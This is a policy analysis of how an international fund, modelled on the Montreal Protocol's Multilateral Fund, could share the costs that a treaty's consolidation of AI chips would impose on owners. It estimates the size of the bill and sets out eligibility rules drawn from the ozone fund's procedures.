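# International funds to share the cost of compute consolidation, on the model of the Montreal Protocol

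## What compute consolidation would ask of chip owners

Compute consolidation means bringing AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities where inspectors can monitor their use. Researchers who want governments to limit the training of very powerful AI systems have proposed it as part of an international treaty, because such training needs thousands of specialized chips, and chips are easier to find and count than software. Under such a treaty, a university, start-up or cloud company that bought and used its chips legally could be ordered to move them, open them to foreign inspectors, switch them off or give them up for destruction. If the treaty has no rule on who bears the resulting loss, the owner bears it, which gives the owner's government a reason to sign late or search carelessly.

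An international fund could spread the loss among the parties, and two older arrangements are useful precedents. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its contribution table for 1994 to 1996, *Annex II Trust Fund Multilateral Fund Scale 1994 1995 and 1996 Contributions* (on InforMEA, a UN treaty database), starts from each country's percentage share of the UN budget and then sets the contributions of developing countries such as Algeria and Argentina to zero. The Nunn–Lugar program, formally Cooperative Threat Reduction, began in 1991 and paid for securing and dismantling weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet states. The United States funded and ran it for its own security.

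Nobody appears to have published a design for a comparable fund for AI chips.

### Why the chips would have to move

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as NVIDIA's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. Chips differ widely in speed, so treaty drafters count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, or 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

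*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is probably the draft treaty that deals most closely with chip owners. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft's fifteen articles, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The rules on chips are there so that compliance with those limits can be checked.

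Owners cannot yet keep their chips where they are under remote monitoring, because today's hardware is not secure enough. Owners could decline the necessary firmware update, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current security features would hold against a determined state. They rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could support remote control against a capable adversary, and they know of no significant progress since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates one popular idea, a limit inside the chip on how much data it can exchange with other chips, as speculative, but rates external limits on cluster size as feasible in the near term. So for now an inspector has to know where a chip is and be able to reach it. The only other feasible option that Scher and colleagues see is physically destroying every existing stockpile.

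### What the MIRI draft would require

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of linked chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same task. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would therefore be covered.

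The line is set this low so that a hidden cluster below it would be impractically slow at reaching the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, though it could still reach the lower limit of 10²². Sixteen H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The line could also change. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible later figure, which would bring an owner of ten H100s under the treaty. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the figure immediately, and the change could last thirty days before it needed approval from the United States and China.

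Each government would have 120 days from entry into force to find the covered clusters in its territory and move them into declared facilities. It would also have to file a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and available serial numbers by then, and update it at least every 90 days. Any later transfer would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Owners could not split a cluster into smaller lots to escape the rule or scrap it without supervision. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working chip until a certificate recorded its supervised destruction. Salvaging or reselling parts would require express permission.

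The chips would stay privately owned throughout. An appendix to the draft explains that what physically happens to them depends mostly on cluster size. The table shows the draft's timetable alongside the time each size of cluster would need to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration | Where the chips go |
|---|---|---|---|
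| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | They stay, if the site can be secured |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 | Above this size they stay, if the site can be secured |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Below this size they move to a larger facility |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | They move |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Above this size they move |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | They stay with the owner |

There is no default for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the outcome would presumably depend on whether inspectors could secure the building. A bigger difficulty is that the deadlines conflict. Article V gives every covered cluster 120 days, but the appendix allows up to two years for clusters between 16 and 100. A small owner who came forward in the tenth month would meet only the appendix's deadline. Anyone writing compensation rules would have to choose one of the two deadlines,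 since paying latecomers would also give owners a reason to wait.

Consolidation would physically disrupt mostly universities and small firms. The companies with the largest data centers would keep their buildings but would have other losses.

### Four kinds of cost

A laboratory with three eight-chip servers, whose chips were worth about $750,000 at the 2025 price, would face the costs of transport, downtime and reinstallation, and would then pay for space and power in somebody else's building. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already use distant chips every day. The comparison holds only in part, because cloud customers choose a provider and accept a price, whereas the laboratory would have to go wherever there was room. Some of that room might still have to be built, according to the draft's own commentary. The laboratory might also have to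 move twice, because the technical body could order a government to consolidate its chips into fewer sites. Most of these expenses would be invoiced, so a fund could check them.

Lost use is much harder to price. A company that built a data center to train frontier models could still run existing models in it, but could not train new ones above the limit. That limit is below the roughly 3×10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips or cap the chips' speed, so that inspectors could tell permitted work from prohibited work. Where no available method gives inspectors enough assurance, Article VII requires the hardware to be off and inspectors to keep verifying that it is.

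Under that last rule, an owner could meet every obligation and still lose all the income from the chips because verification methods were not good enough yet. AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so a two-year shutdown might use up most of their commercial value even if the owner got them back undamaged. Estimating the loss would require a forecast of what the owner would otherwise have earned, which the owner would have good reason to inflate.

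Chip owners would lose the most if they had to surrender or destroy their chips, but the draft contains no general order to destroy them. Scher and colleagues considered one. Without existing chips, a government that broke the treaty would first have to rebuild the means of making them, which would give other governments additional years to respond. They concluded that this benefit was not clearly worth giving up all AI chips. Owners would still lose hardware in particular cases. A state that withdrew from the treaty would have to send its covered clusters abroad, to an approved body's control, or make them permanently inoperable. A state that violated the treaty might have to relinquish AI hardware, and as a last resort other parties could seize or destroy it. The web version of the commentary, If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, lists easier destruction among the advantages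 of gathering the chips, where the paper uses the milder word "disable".

These penalties are aimed at states, but private companies own many of the chips. A company could lose its property because of a government decision it may have opposed. A fund would presumably refuse to pay wrongdoers, but it would need to decide whether such a company is one. If the destruction was supervised, the certificate would prove the loss, but the value of the chips on the day they were destroyed would be harder to prove.

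Inspection costs less than these at any one time, but it is ongoing. Owners would have to accept continuous on-site verification, which might involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters on power and network traffic, and reruns of workloads that the operator had declared. Older buildings would need new security equipment. The costs would be split among the technical body, which would coordinate; the treaty parties, which would do much of the monitoring with their own personnel and intelligence services; and the operator, which would supply staff time and floor space. A fund could cover an operator's one-off refit fairly easily. Whether it should also commit to paying for as long as the treaty lasts, possibly decades, is a separate question.

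### What AI treaty proposals say about paying owners

The MIRI draft's fifteen articles include only one clause on who pays. Under Article III(5), members of the Executive Council fund the coalition's "regular budget" through assessed contributions, which are mandatory payments set by an agreed scale. The Council, initially the United States and China, would set that scale by consensus. The clause would naturally cover the technical body's staff and offices, but it does not extend to a laboratory's moving costs or a company's idle data center. No other article provides for compensation.

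The commentary comes closer in a passage on precedents for Article V, where Scher and colleagues suggest that consolidation in the United States might use the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. American taxpayers would then compensate owners of chips in the United States, while owners of chips elsewhere would depend on their own country's law. It is also unclear how much the clause would ordinarily help owners, because the draft leaves the chips in private hands, and American courts have generally been slower to order compensation for restricting the use of property than for seizing it.

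In an appendix on methods for finding chips, Scher and colleagues say outright that governments may offer compensation. Governments could buy chips and place them in monitored facilities, or let owners keep their chips and offer inducements such as subsidized electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. These payments are meant to help find chips, and Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful in domestic searches for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000. They give no rating at 10,000 and above, where the authorities already know where to look. Owners would therefore receive offers because they were hard to find, regardless of their losses. Each government would also pay for its own program, with no arrangement for sharing the expense with other states.

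Scher and Lisa Thiergart had already proposed something similar in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which recommends tax incentives or infrastructure support for small owners, such as academic institutions and start-ups, who put their chips in large data centers. This proposal comes closest to addressing the moving costs described above, and national governments would carry it out too.

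Beyond these passages, no known AI treaty proposal from 2025 or 2026 contains a clause that compensates chip owners or divides their losses among the parties, though new proposals appear often and one may exist. The proposals follow other models. Belfield (2025) bases his on nuclear control, with an International AI Agency in the role of the nuclear inspectorate and a Secure Chips Agreement in that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. ICT4Peace (2026) starts from the bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis and would limit binding rules to AI systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only the technical side of chip tracking and inspections and expressly leaves commercial frictions aside.

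Proposals that offer states something for joining tend to offer access. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a joint research initiative that would pool resources and talent. The MIRI draft allows parties to keep and use AI chips under supervision and denies them to everyone else. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of that draft described civilian nuclear power as "sort of compensation" for the countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Access may well be a good reason for a government to sign, but it does little for a laboratory with three servers, which already had access to its chips.

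A separate literature on AI funding is about building capacity in poorer countries. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes auctioning permits for computing power and spending the revenue on AI infrastructure and audit capacity in emerging economies, so chip users would pay into the scheme. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends AI development bonds and funding for participation in negotiations. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) compares existing international funds, including the Adaptation Fund for climate projects, as models for financing AI in lower-income countries, and excludes commercial spending on AI infrastructure from its definition of funding. These schemes could be useful models for administering a chip fund, but they finance acquiring computing power, while consolidation would require payment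 for giving some of it up.

MIRI's work does cite the Montreal Protocol. The same talk presents it as a precedent for banning something dangerous, and the draft uses it to show that Congress will change domestic law to carry out a treaty, as it did when it amended the Clean Air Act. The draft makes no use of the Protocol's fund.

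## How large the bill could be and in which countries it would fall

By the end of 2025, buyers worldwide had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s for roughly $340 billion. The count comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that infers chip numbers from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Only 12 to 16 million of those H100-equivalents were probably running at the time, since a chip can take a quarter or two to get from the seller into a working data center. A treaty would also have to deal with the chips that were not yet running.

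Estimates like these can change by billions of dollars. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, and cut its ownership total by about a million H100-equivalents. At the average purchase price, a million cost $17 billion, perhaps three times what the Multilateral Fund has spent since 1991. A chip fund would eventually base its payments on the treaty's own register, but governments would have to agree on the fund's size before the register existed.

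### What the chips are worth

Epoch AI's sales table lists how many chips of each type the main designers sold in each quarter since 2022, and roughly what the buyers paid. Its cost column adds up to $304 billion, but that total needs two corrections. The first is to the number of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for its own data centers. The table includes about 2.5 million of them, and Epoch AI later cut that number to 1.4 million. At $4,000 a chip, this lowers the total by about $4 billion.

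The table also omits most of Nvidia's sales in November and December 2025. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $62.3 billion in the quarter that ended in late January 2026, and about 73% of that quarter fell in 2025. Epoch AI attributes 80 to 85% of data-center revenue to computing hardware and the rest to networking, so the missing sales are about $37 billion. The corrected total is $337 billion, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent.

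Chips lose value quickly, and Epoch AI thinks a typical working life is between three and six years. In the next table, each year's purchases lose an equal share of their price every year, as if all were bought in the middle of the year. A chip bought in mid-2025 had therefore lost a sixth of its price by the end of that December on a three-year life, or a twelfth on a six-year life.

| Year of sale | Purchase price | Value at end of 2025, three-year life | Value at end of 2025, six-year life |
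|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 billion | $0 | $4 billion |
| 2023 | $32 billion | $5 billion | $19 billion |
| 2024 | $107 billion | $54 billion | $80 billion |
| 2025 | $188 billion | $156 billion | $172 billion |
| Total | $337 billion | $215 billion | $275 billion |

These values cover chips alone, but an owner who surrendered a chip might also lose the server around it. A complete eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its chips, according to one breakdown that Epoch AI cites. Adding 38% to the higher total gives $380 billion. A reasonable range for the value of all the world's AI hardware at the end of 2025, excluding buildings, is therefore $215 billion to $380 billion, or about $11,000 to $19,000 per H100-equivalent.

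The range is already out of date. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $39.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $75.2 billion in the same quarter a year later. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If chip purchases grow at that 70% rate in 2026, they will total about $320 billion, and the depreciated value of all chips, without servers, will be $380 billion to $510 billion by December. Buying out the same share of the world's chips would then cost nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

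### Who owns the chips and where they are

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's methodology also lists three other American owners, the cloud company CoreWeave with about 850,000 H100-equivalents, xAI with 550,000 and Tesla with 120,000. Together the eight owned about 79%.

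Chinese companies officially held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 6%. Nvidia chips made up about 400,000 of these, and the rest came from Huawei. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei sold 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Smugglers may have brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million in those two years, in breach of American export controls, which would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 14%. A fund would have to decide whether smuggled chips qualify. Refusing to pay for them would encourage their owners to keep them hidden, but it would be awkward for the United States to contribute to a fund that reimbursed people for evading its laws.

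The chips' location is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't break down chips by location, though it notes that American cloud companies often build abroad and that most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts large AI systems by host country, but its figures are from March 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has multiplied since.

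| Country | Share by location, March 2025 | Share by owner, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 75% | at least 79% |
| China | about 15% | 7 to 14%, with smuggled chips |
| Everywhere else | about 10% | 8 to 14%, with some smaller American owners |

The two columns differ in date and coverage, so subtracting one from the other would not show how many American-owned chips are abroad. Their figures would differ even with perfect data, because chips are often located outside their owner's home country.

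Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center in Malaysia with 50,000 H100-equivalents, which cost it about $850 million. Under the MIRI draft, the Malaysian government would be responsible for registering and consolidating the chips. If the chips had to be switched off, the company's shareholders would lose the income, while Malaysia would lose some jobs, tax revenue and electricity sales. The customer might be from a third country, such as China, whose companies reportedly rent American chips in offshore data centers. US export rules allowed such rentals as of early 2026.

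If the fund paid by location, it would count this loss as Malaysian, though most of the money would go to an American company. If it paid by the owner's nationality, Malaysia might get nothing. Outside investors or a joint venture sometimes own part of a data center that carries a technology company's name, and lenders may hold its chips as collateral, so under either rule an owner could rearrange the paperwork to put the loss in whichever country qualified for payment.

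Planned data centers in the Gulf could make this problem much bigger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 864 H100-equivalents for each megawatt its computing equipment draws. At that density, the Emirati project alone could hold about four million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the world's total at the end of 2025, if its developers built all of it and all 5 gigawatts went to computing equipment. The rule deciding whether its loss counted as Emirati or American could then matter more than any other eligibility rule.

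The companies best known for AI would often have no claim as owners. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, but according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) they own very little of the hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others. Payments for lost chips would go to those owners, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have to recover what they could under their rental contracts.

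China's share also depends on whether the fund measures capacity or spending. Its official 6% of capacity represents about 13% of the money spent, because Chinese buyers paid far more for each unit of computing power. The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy US export controls, sold for about $12,000 and had 15% of an H100's capacity. In the sales table, Huawei chips and Nvidia's models for the Chinese market together cost about $41,000 per H100-equivalent. Google paid about $7,000 for the same capacity in its own TPUs.

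If the fund reimbursed purchase prices, it would pay about six times as much to retire a unit of Chinese capacity as a unit of Google's. A flat rate per H100-equivalent would be cheaper to administer but would pay many Chinese owners much less than they had spent. China would probably insist on purchase prices, and would have a fair case, since American export controls were one reason its companies paid so much per unit of capacity.

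### If only small clusters move

The cheapest version of consolidation would leave large data centers where they are, under inspection, and move only clusters between the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and about 1,000. No public count of such clusters exists. Large companies own most chips, and Epoch AI thinks that "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia hardware that it cannot assign to a named owner. Many of their sites would be above the 1,000 limit and so would not move. Small clusters might then hold 1 to 5% of the world's capacity, or 200,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents. This range is a guess, and the cost estimate depends on it more than on anything else.

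An owner cannot use a chip for a while when it is moved. CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from newly delivered hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year, so one to three months is a reasonable estimate of the time lost. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and is busy 80% of the time. At that rate, the owner would lose about $1,200 a month per chip, or $1,200 to $3,500 in total.

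Transport, insurance and reinstallation might add 5 to 10% of the server's price, though this assumption needs better evidence. Complete H100 servers list at about $35,000 per chip, so this adds $1,750 to $3,500 and brings the total to between $2,900 and $7,000 for each chip moved. A laboratory with three eight-chip servers would lose between $70,000 and $168,000. Its chips cost about $600,000 at the $25,000 each in Epoch AI's sales table, or $750,000 at the MIRI draft's higher price.

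The bill for all the small clusters together ranges from about $600 million (200,000 chips at $2,900 each) to $7 billion (a million chips at $7,000 each). Large sites would still need cameras, meters and secure rooms, which would add $2.5 billion if there were 500 sites and each refit cost $5 million. The site count and refit cost are placeholders too. The total would then be roughly $3 billion to $10 billion, excluding the continuing cost of inspectors.

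### If some chips stand idle for a year

If chips must be switched off because inspectors cannot verify their use, the simplest measure of the annual loss is depreciation, since the chips would age without earning anything. Spreading the $337 billion purchase price of the world's chips over six years gives $56 billion a year. Adding 38% for servers and assuming a three-year life gives $155 billion a year. Idling a tenth of the chips for a year would therefore cost $6 billion to $16 billion.

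*The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over the center's life. A tenth of the world's chips is 2 million H100-equivalents, which would fill about 23 such data centers at Abilene's density. The total would be about $12 billion, which is within the range above. This is only a rough check, because a late opening and a shutdown are different events and the figures may agree partly by chance.

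Owners would certainly ask for more than depreciation, because a fund that covered only that would leave them to absorb the lost profit. At the rents Epoch AI assumes, 2 million H100-equivalents would bring in $17 billion to $28 billion a year before electricity and staff costs, and rents rose by about 30% in early 2026.

A tenth may also be too low. The five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 30% of all those sold. If inspectors could not verify what any of them were doing, and all that hardware had to be switched off for a year, the cost would be $17 billion to $47 billion.

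### If some chips are bought out and destroyed

A fund that bought chips to destroy them would pay their remaining value. A tenth of the $215 billion to $380 billion range is $22 billion to $38 billion, and 30% is $65 billion to $114 billion. The range excludes the data centers, on the assumption that owners could reuse the buildings and power connections. Some owners would find no tenant, which would make the true loss larger.

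At these rates, $100 billion would buy between a quarter and just under half of the AI hardware that existed at the end of 2025. The amount is only an illustration for working out how countries might divide a bill. Nobody has proposed a fund of that size, and a real buyout might cost far less or several times as much.

### How the bill compares with other spending

The four largest American builders of data centers could cover any of these sums with a few weeks' investment. After first-quarter results, their combined spending plans for 2026 came to $725 billion, or almost $2 billion a day (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The total has since risen because Amazon raised its plan to $220 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*).

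The two older programs were much smaller. The Multilateral Fund has spent roughly $5 billion since 1991. Nunn–Lugar and its related programs cost between $10 billion and $20 billion, depending on which agencies' work one includes. These are order-of-magnitude figures, not adjusted for inflation.

| Case or program | Cost | Days of the four companies' planned 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Small clusters move, large sites stay | $3–10 billion | 2–5 |
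| 10% of chips idle for a year | $6–16 billion | 3–8 |
| 30% of chips idle for a year | $17–47 billion | 8–23 |
| 10% of chips bought out and destroyed | $22–38 billion | 11–19 |
| 30% of chips bought out and destroyed | $65–114 billion | 33–57 |
| Illustrative bill | $100 billion | 50 |
| Multilateral Fund, lifetime | about $5 billion | 3 |
| Nunn–Lugar, lifetime | about $10–20 billion | 5–10 |

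Moving small clusters is the only case whose cost is clearly within the range of past funds. Idling a tenth of the chips would cost more than the Multilateral Fund has over its lifetime, but less than Nunn–Lugar did. The buyouts would cost more than either program, and no treaty fund appears to have handled anything close to $100 billion.

Even the affordable case would be harder to finance than the totals suggest, because the older programs spread their spending over decades. The Multilateral Fund has spent an average of around $150 million a year. A chip fund on the MIRI draft's timetable would need at least $3 billion within two years, an amount the Multilateral Fund would take about twenty years to spend at its average rate.

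The biggest owners could plausibly be asked to bear their own costs, since a company that invests $200 billion a year can survive the loss of some older chips. That argument is weaker if the treaty also shuts down the business that justified the investment, and it doesn't apply to universities or small cloud companies that have no such income.

The international share of the bill depends on whether the United States and China compensate their own owners. If the $100 billion loss were spread evenly over the world's capacity, American owners would lose about $79 billion and Chinese owners $7 billion to $14 billion. The remaining owners, including some smaller American ones, would lose $8 billion to $14 billion. A fund that paid only this last group would be about the size of Nunn–Lugar, even if the buyout took a quarter or more of the world's AI chips.

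## How the Multilateral Fund decides which costs to pay

The Multilateral Fund pays the difference between what a factory spends under the Montreal Protocol and what it would have spent without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, so the fund has developed rules for estimating it and for deciding whose costs count. Since 1991 the fund has approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the Protocol's parties on how much money the fund needs.

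A chip fund could probably copy much of the procedure, but the list of eligible costs would be harder to copy because its drafters wrote it for factories that could switch to a different chemical.

### What Article 10 promises

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the fund, after some developing countries had made financial help a condition of joining. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had proposed an interim mechanism for 1991 to 1993 in UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), and a permanent fund later replaced it.

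The permanent fund's legal basis is *Article 10* of the amended Protocol, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. In it, the parties undertake to meet "all agreed incremental costs" that developing countries incur to comply, but a cost counts only once the fund's governing committee has agreed to it. Contributions must be in addition to other aid. A country that gets part of a cost from another funding mechanism can't claim that part again, and the fund needs the recipient government's consent before it pays anyone.

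The Multilateral Fund supports Article 5 parties, which are developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of CFCs (the refrigerants the Protocol first targeted) and halons (chemicals used to put out fires). Because the threshold is based on chemical use rather than income, the list includes some rich countries, such as Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also includes China.

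If a chip fund adopted this list unchanged, owners in China and the Gulf could claim money from it. A test of chips per person might exclude the Gulf. The planned Emirati data center alone could hold four million H100-equivalents in a country of about eleven million people, or more than one for every three residents. Assuming three-quarters of the world's chips were in the United States at the end of 2025, it had about one for every 23 residents.

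### From country plan to committee vote

A government starts a claim by drawing up a country program for complying with the Protocol. An international agency then helps the government and its companies turn the program into projects. Under the fund's terms of reference, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*, UNEP gathers data, the UN Development Programme helps with feasibility studies, and the World Bank manages the financing. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) has since joined them. TEAP's estimates add an average of 9.6% to project costs for the agencies' fees.

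The proposal then goes to the Executive Committee. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, the committee approves country programs and any project whose agreed incremental cost exceeds $500,000. A government that disagrees with a decision on a smaller project can ask the committee to review it. Many projects are small. At one recent meeting, the committee approved 43 UNIDO projects in 22 countries, including a pilot at a shrimp exporter's refrigeration plant in Ecuador. They total $14 million, an average of about $330,000 each, according to *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, a UNIDO press release on Zawya.

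The committee can also settle a country's costs years in advance. In a multi-year agreement, the committee and the government agree on a starting level of consumption, a schedule of reductions and a total payment, which the fund releases in instalments. The fund is financing the phase-out of HCFCs this way. These chemicals replaced CFCs in many products but also damage the ozone layer. Of the 144 Article 5 parties, 116 have agreements that cover their whole HCFC phase-out. The fund will not pay those countries for any further HCFC reductions, even if they later change their targets.

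A multi-year agreement would suit a chip treaty well. A government could accept a fixed total for moving a certain number of H100-equivalents and settle with the owners itself, which would spare the committee thousands of small claims. The ban on paying twice would be a problem if the MIRI draft's technical body ordered owners to move again, because they would have to pay for the second move themselves.

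The Executive Committee has seven members from Article 5 parties and seven from the other parties. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19* lists Brazil, India and Kuwait among the first group for 2026, and Australia, Japan and the United States among the second. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group.

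When all fourteen members vote, a two-thirds majority is ten votes. A proposal backed by seven contributors and three developing countries would have ten votes but still fail, because three is not a majority of the seven developing countries. Any four members of one group can therefore block a payment or a new rule. The same double majority applies when all the Protocol's parties vote on the fund. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a 1999 case study, describes the equal voting powers as "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries.

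The equal votes protect claimants, because contributors alone cannot decide which costs are "agreed". They also protect contributors from a majority of claimants voting themselves money. The MIRI draft has no similar safeguard. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so a Malaysian or Brazilian owner's government would have no vote on the rules for compensation.

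### The formula and the list of eligible costs

The fund's rules amount to a short formula:

**Payment = (capital cost + extra operating cost over a fixed period − savings) × eligible share of ownership**

Suppose a locally owned refrigerator factory buys $400,000 of new equipment to replace its CFC line. The substitute chemical costs an extra $50,000 a year, which the fund covers for the first two years and the factory pays after that. The new line saves $60,000 in maintenance over those two years, so the incremental cost is $440,000 ($400,000 plus $100,000 minus $60,000).

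The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, the indicative list of incremental costs, sets out the principles behind the formula. An applicant should choose the most cost-effective option, and reviewers should check that no item appears twice. Reviewers should also consider whether the owner could put existing buildings and machines to another use, which would reduce the amount written off. They count savings case by case. The fund pays extra operating costs only for a transition period. The Executive Committee decides how long payments last in each industry, with the aim of giving companies a reason to switch early.

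The London meeting adopted the first version of the list, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, and the parties barely changed its wording when they revised the fund's rules two years later. The list covers chemical producers, manufacturers that use the chemicals, and owners of finished equipment. The next table matches its most relevant items to the costs of consolidation. These matches are inferences, since nobody has applied the list to chips.

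| Cost on the Montreal list | Nearest cost for a chip owner | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Converting existing production facilities | Cameras, meters and secure rooms at a site that stays open | The site converts to inspection, not to a substitute |
| Premature retirement or enforced idleness of productive capacity | Chips switched off or destroyed | The capacity must have produced a controlled substance |
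| Net operational cost | Rent and power in a monitored facility | The fund pays only for a transition period |
| Premature modification or replacement of user equipment | A small owner's servers | Lost earnings are not mentioned |
| Destruction of the controlled chemicals, if cost-effective | Supervised scrapping of chips | Covers the work of destruction, not the value destroyed |

The item for premature retirement and enforced idleness, terms that would also describe surrendered and switched-off chips, has two conditions. The idle capacity must have produced a substance that the Protocol controls, and its owner must not have replaced it with capacity for making an alternative. Chemical plants meet these conditions easily, and the fund has paid some of them to close.

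Whether a data center would meet the Multilateral Fund's criteria depends on what the treaty controls. If the treaty controls training runs, a data center built for those runs is comparable to a chemical plant under the Montreal Protocol. If it controls chips, the comparable plant is the chip factory, and the data center is only a customer. The MIRI draft controls both. If a company kept its data center open just to run existing models, the fund could argue that the company had converted its capacity to an alternative use and couldn't claim compensation for idle capacity, even though it had lost the more valuable use.

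The item for equipment owners better fits a university or small company, whose servers are "user equipment". It would cover modifying the servers or replacing them early, but it might not cover six weeks without computing or the value of servers that the owner surrendered and did not replace.

The Multilateral Fund's list of costs is only indicative, so the Executive Committee can accept another kind of cost if someone identifies and quantifies it and the decision follows the parties' criteria. A chip fund's negotiators would do better to include idle time and surrendered hardware in their own list from the start. Otherwise owners would have to decide whether to cooperate before knowing whether the fund would cover their largest costs.

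### Limits on what the fund pays

The first limit is the cut-off date. Capacity installed after it doesn't qualify for funding. Without this limit, a company could build a factory just to have the fund pay for converting it. The Executive Committee set the date at 25 July 1995 for CFC capacity (decision 17/7) and 21 September 2007 for HCFC capacity (decision 60/44). For HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, the parties themselves set the dates in decision XXVIII/2, choosing 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for a group of ten that includes India and the Gulf states.

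The HCFC date is that of the September 2007 meeting where the parties agreed to speed up the HCFC phase-out, so anyone who built an HCFC line afterwards had fair warning. The two HFC dates are the first days of the periods that the parties use to calculate each group's baseline.

A cut-off for chips would exclude far more, because the stock grows so fast. If buyers spend about $320 billion on AI chips in 2026, a cut-off at the end of 2025 would disqualify nearly half of everything bought since 2022. Many of those purchases would have nothing to do with the treaty. A cut-off at signature would be fairer to these owners, but buyers who expected compensation would have less reason to hold back while governments negotiated. The best compromise might be the day governments formally open negotiations, because the date would be public and anyone who bought later would have had warning.

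Projects also have to meet a cost-effectiveness ceiling, usually a maximum payment for each kilogram of chemical that the project eliminates. If the ceiling were $10 and a factory used 50,000 kilograms a year, the fund would pay at most $500,000, even if the owner could document higher costs. Small companies can get more per kilogram in some industries.

The ceilings seem fairly generous in practice. TEAP calculated that ending HCFC consumption would cost $549 million for 2027 to 2029, using the values in the fund's cost guidelines. The total was $428 million, or 22% less, when it used the average values of past manufacturing projects.

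A ceiling for chips would probably be set in dollars per H100-equivalent, but that could be unfair to owners of weak chips. Moving an eight-chip server costs about the same whichever chips it contains, but eight of Nvidia's H20s count as only 1.2 H100-equivalents. A ceiling of $3,000 per H100-equivalent would allow $24,000 for moving an H100 server and $3,600 for an H20 server. A ceiling per server would make more sense for transport and reinstallation.

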